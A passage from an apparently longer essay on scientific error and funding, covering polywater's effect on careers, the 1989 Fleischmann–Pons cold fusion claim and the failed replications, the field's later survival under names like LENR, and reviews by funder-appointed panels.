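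Manning and colleagues also considered whether polywater could be the less stable form, with a high energy barrier stopping it from changing back into ordinary water. This would explain why the oceans had not turned into polywater, but it fits badly with how the liquid formed. Polywater condensed from vapour too thin to produce ordinary water and then did not evaporate, which suggests that it was the more stable form under those conditions. Dissolved impurities easily explain this behaviour, since a salty solution also draws water out of fairly dry air.

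The energy argument, especially Hildebrand's version, was therefore a good reason to doubt polywater from the start. It could not rule polywater out, because some unknown feature of the tubes might have mattered, and it did not indicate what was in them.

### What polywater work did to careers

If abandoning an error ruined careers, scientists would have a strong reason to keep defending it. *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project* (Diamond, 2009) compared scientists who had written on polywater with scientists who never had. Those who had written on it received fewer citations afterwards, whether they had argued for or against it. Diamond valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. He found no effect on the probability that a scientist would leave university employment.

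These are small losses for having taken part in one of the best-known mistakes in modern chemistry. Diamond compared scientists who entered the field with scientists who stayed out, so his study does not measure the effect of leaving early rather than late. Scientists also chose whether to work on polywater, and those drawn to a fashionable subject may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect later citations.

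Deryagin's own career continued for a long time after his concession. Parsons (2019), in *Derjaguin's Water II*, dates his last publication to 1994.

The loss for critics is the more worrying result. Someone had to spend months analysing the contents of these tubes, and once the answer was known, there was little reason to cite the work. Rousseau did well and later chaired a university department, but on average even critics who were right about polywater seem to have lost a little by writing about it.

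## Case history: the attempts to replicate cold fusion in 1989

The electrochemists Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah announced cold fusion at a press conference in Utah on March 23, 1989. They claimed that atomic nuclei were fusing in a glass cell small enough for a laboratory bench. Laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within days, and by early May most physicists had rejected the claim. Fleischmann and Pons never retracted it. The polywater dispute had ended when chemists identified what was in the tubes, but in cold fusion there was no strange substance to analyse, only a difference between two quantities of heat. Most people who looked for that difference did not find it.

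### The cell and the claim

In *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, Fleischmann and Pons (1989) described passing a current between a coil of platinum wire and a palladium rod in heavy water containing a lithium salt. The current splits the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbles off at the platinum, and deuterium (heavy hydrogen), which enters the palladium. Palladium can hold almost one deuterium atom for every metal atom.

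Fleischmann and Pons calculated that compressing deuterium gas to the same degree as in palladium would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres, and they wondered whether the nuclei might fuse. The comparison was misleading, because nuclei inside palladium are not especially close together. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reports that even when several nuclei occupy one gap in the metal, they are more than twice as far apart as in a deuterium molecule.

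Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than the current could explain, sometimes over 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours. The excess grew with the current and the size of the rod. In another run, a palladium cube partly melted, and the cell and part of its fume cupboard were wrecked. They suggested that the cube had ignited but gave no heat measurement for it. A chemical explosion is also possible. These cells give off deuterium and oxygen, and a spark from a power supply later blew up a small cell at Caltech.

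### How to calculate excess heat

A calorimeter is a device for measuring heat. Fleischmann and Pons used a vacuum flask standing in a water bath at a constant temperature. A warmer flask loses heat to the bath faster, so the temperature difference gives the heat output, once someone has calibrated the flask with a heater of known power. They then subtracted the heat that the current should have produced:

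excess power = heat output − current × (voltage − 1.54 volts)

The 1.54 volts accounts for the energy used to split the water. If the deuterium and oxygen escape as gas, that energy leaves with them and doesn't heat the cell.

In Fleischmann and Pons's test of a rod 0.4 cm thick at a medium current, the cell received about 3.9 watts of electrical power. The escaping gases should have carried off 1.2 watts, leaving about 2.65 watts of heat. They calculated a heat output of 4.4 watts, an excess of 1.75 watts. But if all the gas had recombined into heavy water inside the cell, the 1.2 watts would have stayed as heat, and the excess would have been only about 0.5 watts. In seven of their nine measurements on rods, complete recombination would have accounted for the entire excess. Fleischmann and Pons answered that they had to top up the cells with as much heavy water as they would expect if the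 gases escaped. This is a good reply if they measured the water accurately, but they gave no volumes in the paper.

The temperature reading was another source of error. Suppose a flask is 10°C warmer than its bath when it loses 4 watts. If the thermometer sits in a spot 1°C warmer than the rest of the liquid, the calculated heat loss will be 0.4 watts too high. Calibration does not remove this error unless the liquid circulates the same way during the experiment as it did during calibration. Fleischmann and Pons relied on gas bubbles to stir the cell.

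Some of the most impressive numbers were also extrapolations. Fleischmann and Pons got the largest excess in the paper, 26.8 watts, by multiplying the result from a 1.25 cm rod by eight to represent a 10 cm rod. The well-known claim that the cell produced four times the power supplied seems to come from a calculation for a cell running at 0.5 volts. Nathan Lewis, an electrochemist at Caltech, thought this voltage was about six times too low.

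### The missing neutrons

Physicists had a simpler objection. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, there are two common outcomes, and they are about equally likely. One produces a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV. One watt is 6.24 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts per second, so the number of fusions needed for one watt is:

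(6.24 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (3.65 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² per second

About half of these 1.7 trillion fusions should each release a neutron, which makes nearly a trillion neutrons per second.

Fleischmann and Pons reported both heat and neutrons for the 0.4 cm rod at the medium current. Fusion producing its 1.75 watts of heat should have released about 1.5 trillion neutrons per second, but they reported 40,000, nearly 40 million times too few. The physicist David Goodstein asked a nuclear physicist at Caltech about the claim on the evening of the press conference and was told, "If it were true, they'd both be dead," as he recalls in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*

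Fleischmann and Pons had noticed the discrepancy themselves, and in their paper they attributed most of the heat to "an hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes". Goodstein worked out that nearly every fusion in such a process would have to leave an intact helium-4 nucleus, which normally happens about once in a million fusions, and do so without the usual gamma ray. The surrounding metal could hardly cause this change, because the fastest events in a crystal are about a billion times slower than the fusion reaction.

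A reaction that made no neutrons would still have been hard to miss. In *Gammas From Cold Nuclear Fusion*, Bailey (1989) considered the fusion outcome that produces tritium and a fast proton. About one in ten million of these protons would produce a gamma ray as it slowed down in the palladium. If this outcome alone supplied one watt, the cell would emit roughly 150,000 gamma rays per second.

There were also good reasons to doubt the 40,000 neutrons. Part of the evidence for them was a peak in the gamma-ray spectrum of the water bath, where hydrogen captures neutrons and emits gamma rays of 2.22 MeV. The original paper gave this energy as 2.5 MeV. An erratum corrected it and reduced the vertical scale of the graph by a factor of 25. Richard Petrasso, Ronald Parker and their colleagues at MIT measured the gamma rays that neutrons produce in water, and found that the published peak had the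 wrong shape and intensity. The published spectrum also lacked the Compton edge, a step at lower energy that appears when gamma rays leave only part of their energy in the detector.

Marvin Hawkins, a student whose name Fleischmann and Pons had accidentally left off their paper, replied that the spectrum the MIT group had taken from a television broadcast did not come from the pair's laboratory. *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann*, published by New Energy Times, a site sympathetic to cold fusion, acknowledges that an important peak moved between 2.2 and 2.5 MeV without a clear explanation. At a meeting in Los Angeles in May, Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in their radiation measurements. They still stood by their heat measurements, but those alone could not show that fusion had caused the heat.

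### Five weeks at Caltech

Lewis's group started the morning after the press conference, with only a newspaper report to go on. According to *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's own magazine Engineering & Science, he gave his postdocs one day for the work, which lasted a month and a half. They guessed the wrong lithium salt and had to start again whenever a new detail reached them. They got a copy of the paper around the end of March. On April 19 they heard a rumour that the palladium had to be cast, and had cast some by the next morning. They later learned that Fleischmann and Pons had not used cast metal.

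In their closest replication, the Caltech researchers matched the Utah experiment's amount of palladium, electrode shape, lithium salt and current. They calculated that the rod would take 33 hours to fill with deuterium, and ran the cell for more than 450 hours. Charles Barnes and other physicists checked the cells with a neutron detector about 100,000 times more sensitive than the one used in Utah, while the chemists measured the heat from identical cells.

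The group also got several false signals. An apparent burst of neutrons turned out to be noise from a faulty connector, and a cell seemed to be heating up because its thermometer had a dying battery. A less careful laboratory could have announced either one as a confirmation.

In late April the group built a replica of the Utah cell from press photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. They added holes in the lid to measure the temperature in several places, and the readings differed even though the gas was bubbling furiously. The group's paper in *Nature*, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), covered several electrolytes and treatments of the metal and reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium.

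### Confirmations, withdrawals and the Baltimore meeting

The early confirmations did not last. On April 10 a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and a group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. On April 12 chemists applauded Pons at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. The next day Georgia Tech withdrew its result, because its neutron detector gave false readings when it warmed up. Researchers at Texas A&M later found bad wiring in their thermometers.

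Another Texas A&M result took longer to discredit. *Production of tritium from D2O electrolysis at a palladium cathode* (Packham, Wolf and colleagues, 1989) reported tritium from eleven cells, but Kevin Wolf said in October 1990 that the tritium had been in the palladium from the start. Robert Huggins at Stanford did run a control with ordinary water, and his heavy-water cells were warmer, but only by about one degree. The different chemistry of the two liquids could explain that difference, and he had not looked for radiation.

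News reports of confirmations were a poor guide to how often the experiment worked. Goodstein says that researchers who seemed to succeed held press conferences, while those who failed mostly went back to other work. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at CERN, found that reports from Western Europe were negative, while those from Brazil, India, the Soviet Union and China were positive. Laboratories in the latter countries had presumably had failures too, but nobody was reporting them. N-ray results had also split by country.

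On April 26 the president of the University of Utah asked Congress for $25 million for a cold fusion centre. Lewis's group dropped its plan to publish its results in a journal before announcing them, and finished its last measurements for the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore. The session on May 1 was so full that the organisers spread about forty talks over two evenings. Steven Koonin, a theorist from Caltech, went through the theoretical problems and blamed the Utah claim on incompetence and perhaps delusion. Lewis then explained how the heat measurements could have gone wrong. Eight of the nine leading speakers said afterwards that they considered the claim dead.

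Two other large efforts reached the same result. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma-Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1990) reports that a matched pair of cells run at MIT for ten days showed neither excess heat nor fusion products. But the palladium rods were only 0.1 cm thick, and Fleischmann and Pons had claimed just 0.08 watts from a rod of that thickness at a medium current, so this was a weaker test of the heat than of the radiation. At Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, David Williams and colleagues tried three types of calorimeter and many metal samples. In November 1989 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of fusion.

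By then most laboratories had moved on. Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) on June 8 that it was continuing only "a much reduced effort", about a month before the board's panel advised the government against special funding. This timing fits failed replication much better than funder withdrawal as the reason laboratories moved on. Goodstein thinks cold fusion failed above all because it contradicted nuclear physics. These explanations are hard to separate, since physicists who thought the effect was impossible needed fewer failed replications to convince them it wasn't real.

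### Why the failures did not persuade the proponents

Fleischmann and Pons never specified the conditions under which the effect had to appear. The most important of these was loading, the number of deuterium atoms in the metal for each palladium atom. Ratios of 0.6 or 0.7 are easy to reach, but higher ones are difficult, partly because the metal can crack and let the deuterium out. Proponents later said that heat appeared only above about 0.85. Fleischmann and Pons had never disclosed their own ratio, and most of the groups that found nothing in 1989 and 1990 had not reported theirs. Proponents could therefore blame those failures on poor loading, and nobody could check whether they were right.

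This excuse was reasonable in itself, since the Caltech group had used the wrong lithium salt for its first week, and a real effect could easily depend on something that nobody had noticed. But an experiment can count against a claim only if the claim's proponents say beforehand what a proper attempt requires. If Fleischmann and Pons had named a loading ratio and a way to measure it in April 1989, Caltech could have run a decisive test within weeks. Goodstein contrasts cold fusion with high-temperature superconductivity, discovered in 1986, where any competent laboratory could follow the recipe and get the result immediately.

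The effect was also supposed to be sporadic, which made single failures weak evidence. Suppose one properly built cell in ten produces heat. A laboratory that runs ten cells will see nothing about 35 percent of the time. The chance that twelve such laboratories will all see nothing is about 1 in 300,000, so bad luck cannot explain many failures together. But a mistake that all twelve laboratories made, such as poor loading, could explain them.

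Fleischmann and Pons reported too few neutrons from a cell that, by their account, was producing heat, so poor loading could not explain the shortage. They needed an unknown reaction to explain it, but that reaction did not explain why other people's cells produced no heat. A physicist who accepted cold fusion had to accept both excuses, as well as fusion between nuclei that were too far apart. Fleischmann and Pons started from heat that they believed they had measured. *Calorimetry of the palladium-deuterium-heavy water system* (Fleischmann, Pons and colleagues, 1990) defended those measurements at length and argued that their simple cells were accurate, but it contained no nuclear measurements.

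### Testing the original or a copy

Robert Wood secretly removed the prism from the original N-ray apparatus at Nancy while its owners said it was working, so they could not blame a badly made copy. Lewis's group had only a copy of the Utah apparatus. The uneven temperatures in it showed how the Utah measurements could have gone wrong, but not that they had. A comparable test in Utah would have been to add a mechanical stirrer and several more thermometers to a cell that was supposedly producing heat. Someone could also have prepared cells with heavy and ordinary water without telling the people measuring the heat which was which. The ordinary water would have been a negative control, and Goodstein says the lack of one was among the most damaging criticisms of the original work.

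Michael Salamon, a physicist at the University of Utah, came closest to repeating the original experiment when he set up radiation detectors around Pons's own cells. In *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons*, Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990) calculated that the surrounding water would capture about 62 percent of any neutrons from one of the cells, and that the resulting gamma rays should have been detectable. They found no sign of fusion. A lawyer for Fleischmann and Pons demanded that they retract the paper, and later apologised. Poor copying could not explain the result, but Salamon only monitored the cells, so a proponent could still say that they had not been producing heat at the time.

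Interfering with the original experiment would also have taken much longer than the three hours Wood needed. A thick rod takes days to load with deuterium, and the heat was supposed to come and go unpredictably, so a blind comparison would have needed many cells and probably months. Fleischmann and Pons would also have had to cooperate.

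## Case history: how cold fusion research outlived its rejection

In December 1993, more than four years after most physicists had given up on cold fusion, 250 scientists met on the Hawaiian island of Maui for the field's fourth international conference. They presented more than 150 papers, according to Goodstein, and treated Fleischmann and Pons as celebrities. Research has continued since, although several of the field's funders and many of the scientists who started it are gone.

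### Undead science

In his 2002 book *Undead Science*, the sociologist Bart Simon applied the title phrase to cold fusion because mainstream scientists considered it dead while a separate community went on studying it. Mosher, in a review of the book, says that Simon drew on a period of research in a fusion laboratory and on exchanges with various scientists, some of whom he quotes anonymously. Britz, in another review, describes the community in the book as researchers diverting grant money, retirees working at home and amateurs.

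Britz valued the timeline and interviews in Simon's book but found it "clearly weak on chemistry and physics". He complained that Simon cites other sociologists even for single words but gives fewer sources for scientific statements. Mosher liked the book more, and mainly regretted that it leaves out the political movement around Lyndon LaRouche, which had promoted fusion power for years. Britz's objection is more serious because, without judging the researchers' measurements, Simon could describe how they kept going but could not say whether they had good reason to.

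The "diverting" of grant money that Goodstein describes was quite ordinary, though the word suggests misconduct. Some scientists had modest support and some freedom in how to spend it, and they spent it on cold fusion. His friend Francesco Scaramuzzi led a group at Frascati, near Rome, that also built a leading device for firing frozen deuterium pellets into conventional fusion experiments. That work gave the group a respectable reason to exist whatever happened to cold fusion.

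The researchers had their own funding and conferences, and later set up their own society and journal. They had become an insulated community, whose work no longer depended on acceptance by the wider field. Goodstein thought this had lowered their standards. Their papers almost never went through refereed journals, and they avoided criticising one another for fear of helping outside critics.

In 1989, critics had demanded that ordinary water be used as a negative control. Scaramuzzi's group reported heat from heavy water and never from ordinary water, but other groups reported heat from ordinary water too. Either ordinary water also produced nuclear heat, which made it useless as a control, or those groups were measuring an error that might also affect the heavy-water results. When Scaramuzzi presented the findings in Rome, he said only that the ordinary-water results "have not been consolidated".

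The field also changed its name. Many participants now call it low-energy nuclear reactions, or LENR. Others prefer "condensed matter nuclear science", a term that Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) date to 2002 in *Gatekeeping*. *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) uses "solid-state fusion". The new names probably make it easier to apply for grants. They also group very different claims together, so evidence for a small nuclear effect can look like evidence for a new source of heat.

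### What happened when the money stopped

The state of Utah provided $5 million in 1989, most of it for a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in the middle of 1991. The main part of *Bad Science*, the journalist Gary Taubes's history of the affair, ends with that closure, according to a review by Britz. By 1993 Fleischmann and Pons were working near Nice, in a laboratory that Technova, a Toyota subsidiary, had built for them. The laboratory closed in 1998 after spending a reported £12 million. Fleischmann had left in 1995 and continued to publish on cold fusion, while Pons stopped speaking about it in public.

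Participants at the Maui meeting heard that Japan's trade ministry had committed $30 million over four years to a programme called "New Hydrogen Energy". The programme ended in 1997, after reportedly spending about $20 million. Its director, Hideo Ikegami, a former proponent, said that it had not achieved what was first claimed. The ministry withdrew because replication had failed, but Japanese research continued. Yasuhiro Iwamura was studying cold fusion at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2012, when the owner of a chain of language schools founded the company Clean Planet to develop it. Iwamura later moved to a joint laboratory that the company set up with Tohoku University. According to Messinger and colleagues, the Tokyo city government awarded Clean Planet one billion yen, about $6.8 million, in 2025.

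Italy's national energy agency, ENEA, had a reason to keep funding cold fusion research. It had gone four months without a budget when Scaramuzzi reported detecting neutrons in April 1989. Within days, Parliament approved the agency's financing, and ENEA promoted him. Goodstein remarks that ENEA could hardly refuse to let him continue after that.

Cold fusion research received other funding later. The University of Missouri opened a cold fusion laboratory in 2012 with $5.5 million from philanthropists, and the European Union gave one project almost €4 million and another €5.7 million for 2020 to 2024.

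Losing a funder therefore closed laboratories and probably ended some people's involvement, but the work kept reappearing elsewhere, partly because a field needs only one willing funder. If twenty possible funders each have a 10 percent chance of saying yes, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. Whether the work continues then depends on the most optimistic funder, even if the other nineteen have judged it correctly.

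Taubes concluded that research on a nonexistent phenomenon can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Some cold fusion researchers need hardly any funding, so refusing them grants would not end their work. In *Jean-Paul Biberian*, an article for the enthusiast site AltSci, Ventura (2026) describes a French physicist who is still experimenting long after retirement. His laboratory takes up 36 square metres of his home near Avignon, according to Ventura's *Cold Fusion & LENR* (2026). He reports 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of nickel-alloy powder and wants to build a reactor that produces several kilowatts.

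### The reputation trap

In 2015 the philosopher Huw Price argued in the magazine Aeon that a "reputation trap" was stopping scientists from assessing cold fusion fairly. Slashdot's *Cold Fusion and the Reputation Trap* quotes his argument that people outside the trap "won't go near it, for fear of falling in", while those inside are too disreputable for their evidence to be considered.

Messinger and colleagues, including Price, give several examples. After Scaramuzzi's careful talk in Rome, his audience seemed to conclude only that a good physicist had not gotten over an obsession. In 2009 the physicist Robert Duncan examined an Israeli laboratory for the television programme *60 Minutes* and said on air that its excess heat looked real. A prominent professor then telephoned him in anger and refused to go through the data. In 1990 an editor at *Nature* had asked in print whether "unrestrained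 mockery" might have finished cold fusion off sooner. *Gatekeeping* acknowledges that its history is incomplete and not impartial, and two of its three authors belong to a team with a government grant for cold fusion research.

The reputation trap is real, but it doesn't keep every scientist away from cold fusion. Duncan went on to found the Missouri laboratory, and the leading critic John Huizenga kept attending the field's conferences for some years. Physicists also need to rely on reputation, because they can't check every claim of free energy themselves. A central example in Price's Aeon essay was Andrea Rossi, an Italian inventor who said he had a working device. Rossi has still not produced one that independent scientists could verify, so those who ignored him on reputation alone missed nothing.

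Price's second argument is that scientists should demand unusually strong evidence before dismissing cold fusion, because the world would lose a great deal if they wrongly dismissed a cheap, clean source of energy. Emergency rooms similarly admit many patients with harmless chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) applies the same reasoning to warnings about catastrophic risks from new technology.

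Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose that working cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, and that a $10 million programme would have an even chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The programme is worth its cost if:

probability that the effect is real × 0.5 × $1 trillion > $10 million

This only requires a probability above 1 in 50,000. Many physicists would call cold fusion impossible, but fewer would bet at those odds.

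One reply is that the probability may really be that low. In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), the biologist Jerry Coyne answered Price by pointing to the missing gamma rays. The heat claim needs three exceptions to known nuclear physics, and the absence of gamma rays is one of them. If the three were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the combined probability would be one in a million. The size of the promised reward is also a poor guide, since anyone can claim that an idea would be worth a trillion dollars.

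A failed test also shows little as long as proponents can blame the metal or the loading. Price's argument supports funding a limited test on terms that both sides accept beforehand, but it gives much less support to an open-ended programme. His argument about the mockery is stronger, because the mockery added no evidence and made it harder to correct a mistake.

### Were the failures of 1989 replications?

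Messinger and colleagues also argue that most of the early failures were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their experiment. They cite a report that the pair found heat in only 10 to 20 percent of their palladium rods. MIT's well-known test used one rod, so by that account it had at least an 80 percent chance of missing a real effect.

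Michael McKubre, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one exact engineering replication, by a French team under Lonchampt in 1996. That team reported excess heat of 0 to 5 percent below 70°C, about 10 percent up to 99°C and as much as 150 percent at boiling. The largest figure comes from the conditions in which heat is hardest to measure. Turning water into steam takes far more energy than throwing it out of the cell as droplets, so a calculation that treats all the missing water as steam will count any droplets as excess heat.

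If the complaint about poor copies rules out negative results from cells that differ from the original, it also rules out positive results from such cells. By McKubre's count, this excludes nearly all of the field's positive results along with the negative ones.

### Google pays for another look

Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015. Two of its engineers had concluded that existing renewable energy would not be enough to deal with climate change, and they thought it was one of the unlikely options worth checking. The company spent about $10 million on some 12 projects involving about 30 researchers, and kept the work confidential until the researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019.

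The group found no evidence for the claimed effects. It also said that the dismissal of cold fusion in 1989 might have been premature, because nobody had credibly produced the conditions the effect supposedly needs. Messinger and colleagues repeat their earlier objection, saying that these experiments were also approximations of the originals.

Still, this was a better test than most in 1989. The researchers had years instead of weeks, wanted the effect to exist, and hadn't staked their reputations on its absence. Their difficulty in reaching the required conditions is also a problem for proponents. American and Japanese groups had reported at the Maui conference that heat almost always appeared once the loading ratio passed 0.85. If this were a reliable method, someone should have been able to demonstrate it to outsiders in the following 25 years.

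### ARPA-E's attempt to end the stalemate

ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, held a workshop on cold fusion in October 2021. In its workshop description, the agency said there was still no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. It described a stalemate in which researchers couldn't get funding without better evidence, which they needed funding to produce.

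ARPA-E announced a programme on low-energy nuclear reactions in September 2022. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) dates the awards to February 17, 2023. The eight grants listed in ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) total $9.96 million. The largest, $2 million, went to MIT to look for neutrons and unusual isotopes. Teams at the University of Michigan and Texas Tech would also measure radiation or analyse materials for the other groups.

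The agency asked for peer-reviewed results and gave nuclear radiation priority over heat. This was sensible, because neutrons and fast protons of the right energy are hard to explain without a nuclear reaction. But the programme would therefore mostly not test the claim of excess heat that made cold fusion famous. A few neutrons from a cell would be interesting physics, but they would not show that Fleischmann and Pons had measured heat correctly.

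ARPA-E's director said the teams would find out whether the area showed promise, or "conclusively show that it does not". The agency gave them at most 30 months. It does not appear to have published an overall verdict. The most prominent result so far comes from an ion-beam experiment.

### Fusion with an ion beam

Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded group's paper, published a beam experiment in *Nature* in 2025 with colleagues at the University of British Columbia. The device, which Shavit describes in *Thunderbird Reactor*, fires deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target 0.3 mm thick, while an electrochemical cell pushes more deuterium into the other side from heavy water. A detector 12 cm away counts neutrons. Switching on the electrochemical cell raised the fusion rate by about 15 percent. The device used 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion.

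The Canadian experiment does not confirm the 1989 claim, although it also used palladium, heavy water and an electric current. Its fusion came from deuterium ions fired at the palladium, and physicists have known since 1934 that firing deuterium at a solid target containing deuterium causes fusion. The ions hit the palladium with thousands of times more energy than the few volts in a Utah cell could give them. The electrochemistry only added more deuterium for them to hit. Berlinguette's group also recognised fusion by its neutrons, which were almost entirely missing in 1989. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed 1.75 watts from one of their rods, nearly two billion times the fusion power of the Canadian device.

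The ARPA-E money paid for a similar experiment at lower energies. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils, with and without electrochemical loading. They varied the collision energy from 6.5 down to 0.25 thousand electronvolts (keV). Two deuterium nuclei repel each other, so they fuse at these energies only by quantum tunnelling, and the probability of tunnelling falls very steeply as they slow down. For bare nuclei, it is roughly proportional to:

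e^(−31.4 ÷ √E), where E is the collision energy in keV

This factor shrinks about 10²² times as the energy drops from 6.5 to 0.25 keV. The measured rate fell at first but levelled off below about 2.5 keV. At the lowest energy, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei.

That number is enormous mostly because the prediction is so tiny. The fusion rates remain many orders of magnitude too low to produce useful energy, as Karahadian and colleagues say. They suggest that electrons and defects in the metal may partly shield the nuclei from each other, but they can't yet explain the plateau. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Communications* on July 18, mentions compact neutron generators as a possible use.

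The plateau needs independent checks, because a small share of ions with more energy than intended could produce something similar. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) offers some support, reporting a plateau in palladium for ions below 6 keV, or 3 keV on the collision-energy scale that Karahadian and colleagues use. It attributes the plateau to "thermal" fusion, a bolder interpretation that would bring the subject closer to the 1989 claim if the reaction also happened without a beam.

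When Karahadian and colleagues tried electrolysis with the beam off, their proton signal dropped to background. This was the part of their experiment that most resembled the original Utah work, and they saw no fusion in it. It only partly tested the Utah claim, because they used an acid instead of a lithium salt and did not measure heat.

### Retirement and new recruits

Many of the field's leading figures have died, including Fleischmann in 2012 and McKubre in 2025. Ventura has also interviewed David Nagel, who was already a senior Navy scientist when his superiors asked him to look into the Utah claim in 1989. These are only a few well-known people, and there seems to be no survey of cold fusion researchers' ages, so nobody can say how quickly the original group is shrinking.

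A field that recruits older scientists can have a high average age for decades without dying out. If nobody had joined cold fusion after 1989 and 2.5 percent of the original members had retired each year, fewer than 8 percent would be left now, 37 years later. But that calculation assumes that people stop working when they retire. In cold fusion, retirement can remove the two main obstacles, a lack of time and the risk to a career. Biberian carried on after he retired, and the first director of the Missouri laboratory arrived after forty years in naval research.

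Younger researchers have also joined the field. Berlinguette says he did not know enough about cold fusion before 2015 to have an opinion. Micah Karahadian, who carried out all the experiments in the ARPA-E-funded paper, had a national fellowship for graduate students. These examples suggest that Google's involvement and the government grants have made the subject safer to enter, as Price hoped.

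The newcomers, though, mostly fire beams at metals and count particles rather than continue the old work. Their results would be just as interesting if Fleischmann and Pons had never reported any heat. Turnover may therefore slowly end the search for excess heat while research on fusion in metals grows. Someone who was 30 in 1989 is 67 now and could still be reporting excess heat from a home laboratory in the 2040s.

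## Official reviews: panels appointed by funders, and what followed

When scientists disagree about whether research is worth continuing, its funders sometimes appoint a panel to advise them. The panel's report records what informed people thought at the time, and later funding gives some idea of how much their opinion mattered.

The US Department of Energy asked for two reviews of cold fusion. Its Energy Research Advisory Board carried out the first in 1989, and the department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes the second. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) assessed an American intelligence programme that asked supposed psychics to describe distant places. Two older reviews dealt with goals that researchers later largely reached. *Language and Machines* (1966), by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee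 (ALPAC), covered machine translation, and the *Lighthill Report* (1973) covered artificial intelligence.

| Review | Appointed by | Reviewers | Question | Evidence | Advice | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | National Academy of Sciences, for three US agencies | Six members, two of them former translation researchers | How should the agencies support this research? | Costs, reading tests, sample translations, expert testimony | Fund linguistics as a science, and practical aids for translators | Little US government money for about 20 years |
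| AI, 1973 | Britain's Science Research Council | One applied mathematician | How does the field look to an outsider? | Two months of reading and discussion | Favoured automation and brain modelling, criticized the work between them | Loss of confidence in Britain for almost a decade |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | US energy secretary | 23 members, mostly scientists | Is there anything in it, and what should the department do? | Six laboratory visits, a workshop, papers, private reports | No special programme, but modest grants for focused experiments | No federal centre; research continued on other money |
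| Remote viewing, 1995 | CIA, at Congress's request | A supporter, a skeptic and two methodologists new to the subject | Is it valid, and is it useful? | About 80 publications, interviews, users' ratings | Stop using it for intelligence | The programme closed |
| Cold fusion, 2004 | Department of Energy, at researchers' request | 18 unnamed scientists | Is the evidence conclusive, and is more research justified? | A paper and six talks by proponents | Nearly the same as in 1989 | No special federal programme until 2022 |

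### Cold fusion in 1989

James Watkins, the energy secretary, asked for a review on April 24, 1989, a week before the leading speakers at the Baltimore meeting declared cold fusion dead. In his letter he asked what research might lead to a practical use, so he had apparently not made up his mind. But at least one panel member, Steven Koonin, had made up his mind and attacked the Utah claim at Baltimore.

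Panel members visited the University of Utah, Brigham Young University, Texas A&M, Caltech, Stanford and the research institute SRI International in June and July. While they were at Texas A&M, the group that had announced excess heat in April withdrew its results. The panel also examined how other laboratories measured heat. Every positive result it could study in detail had experimental problems, although no laboratory had all of them.

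The most useful comparison was between open and closed cells. Open cells, like those in Utah, need a correction for the energy in the escaping gas. A closed cell needs no correction because it contains a catalyst that turns all the gas back into heavy water. The panel found that researchers had very rarely reported excess heat from closed cells. If the heat came from fusion in the palladium, it should have appeared in closed cells too.

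The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion was a useful energy source or that a nuclear process had caused the reported heat. It did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. It thought it impossible to settle every claim, because proponents could dismiss any negative result as a cell that had not worked, and one genuine episode, however short, would have been revolutionary.

The panel advised against any special funding or research centres, first in a July draft and then in the final version, which the full board approved unanimously in November. *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the draft. The panel was also "sympathetic toward modest support" for focused, cooperative experiments through the ordinary grant system. It wanted researchers to use closed cells, exchange materials between laboratories, and look for heat and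 fusion products in the same cell at the same time. These were good instructions for a decisive test, but the panel could not make anyone follow them.

The panel estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments without a special programme. Its advice gave the government a respectable reason not to pay for the $25 million centre that the University of Utah wanted.

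### Cold fusion again in 2004

In late 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Department of Energy to review the field again. Koonin was still skeptical but told Physics Today that nobody was smart enough to call the effect absolutely impossible. Peter Hagelstein of MIT, one of the group, said in Physics Today's *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion*, "If the review is done properly, it should come back with a thumbs up." This is close to the experimenter's regress, because if a proper review is one that finds in favour of cold fusion, an unfavourable verdict only discredits the review.

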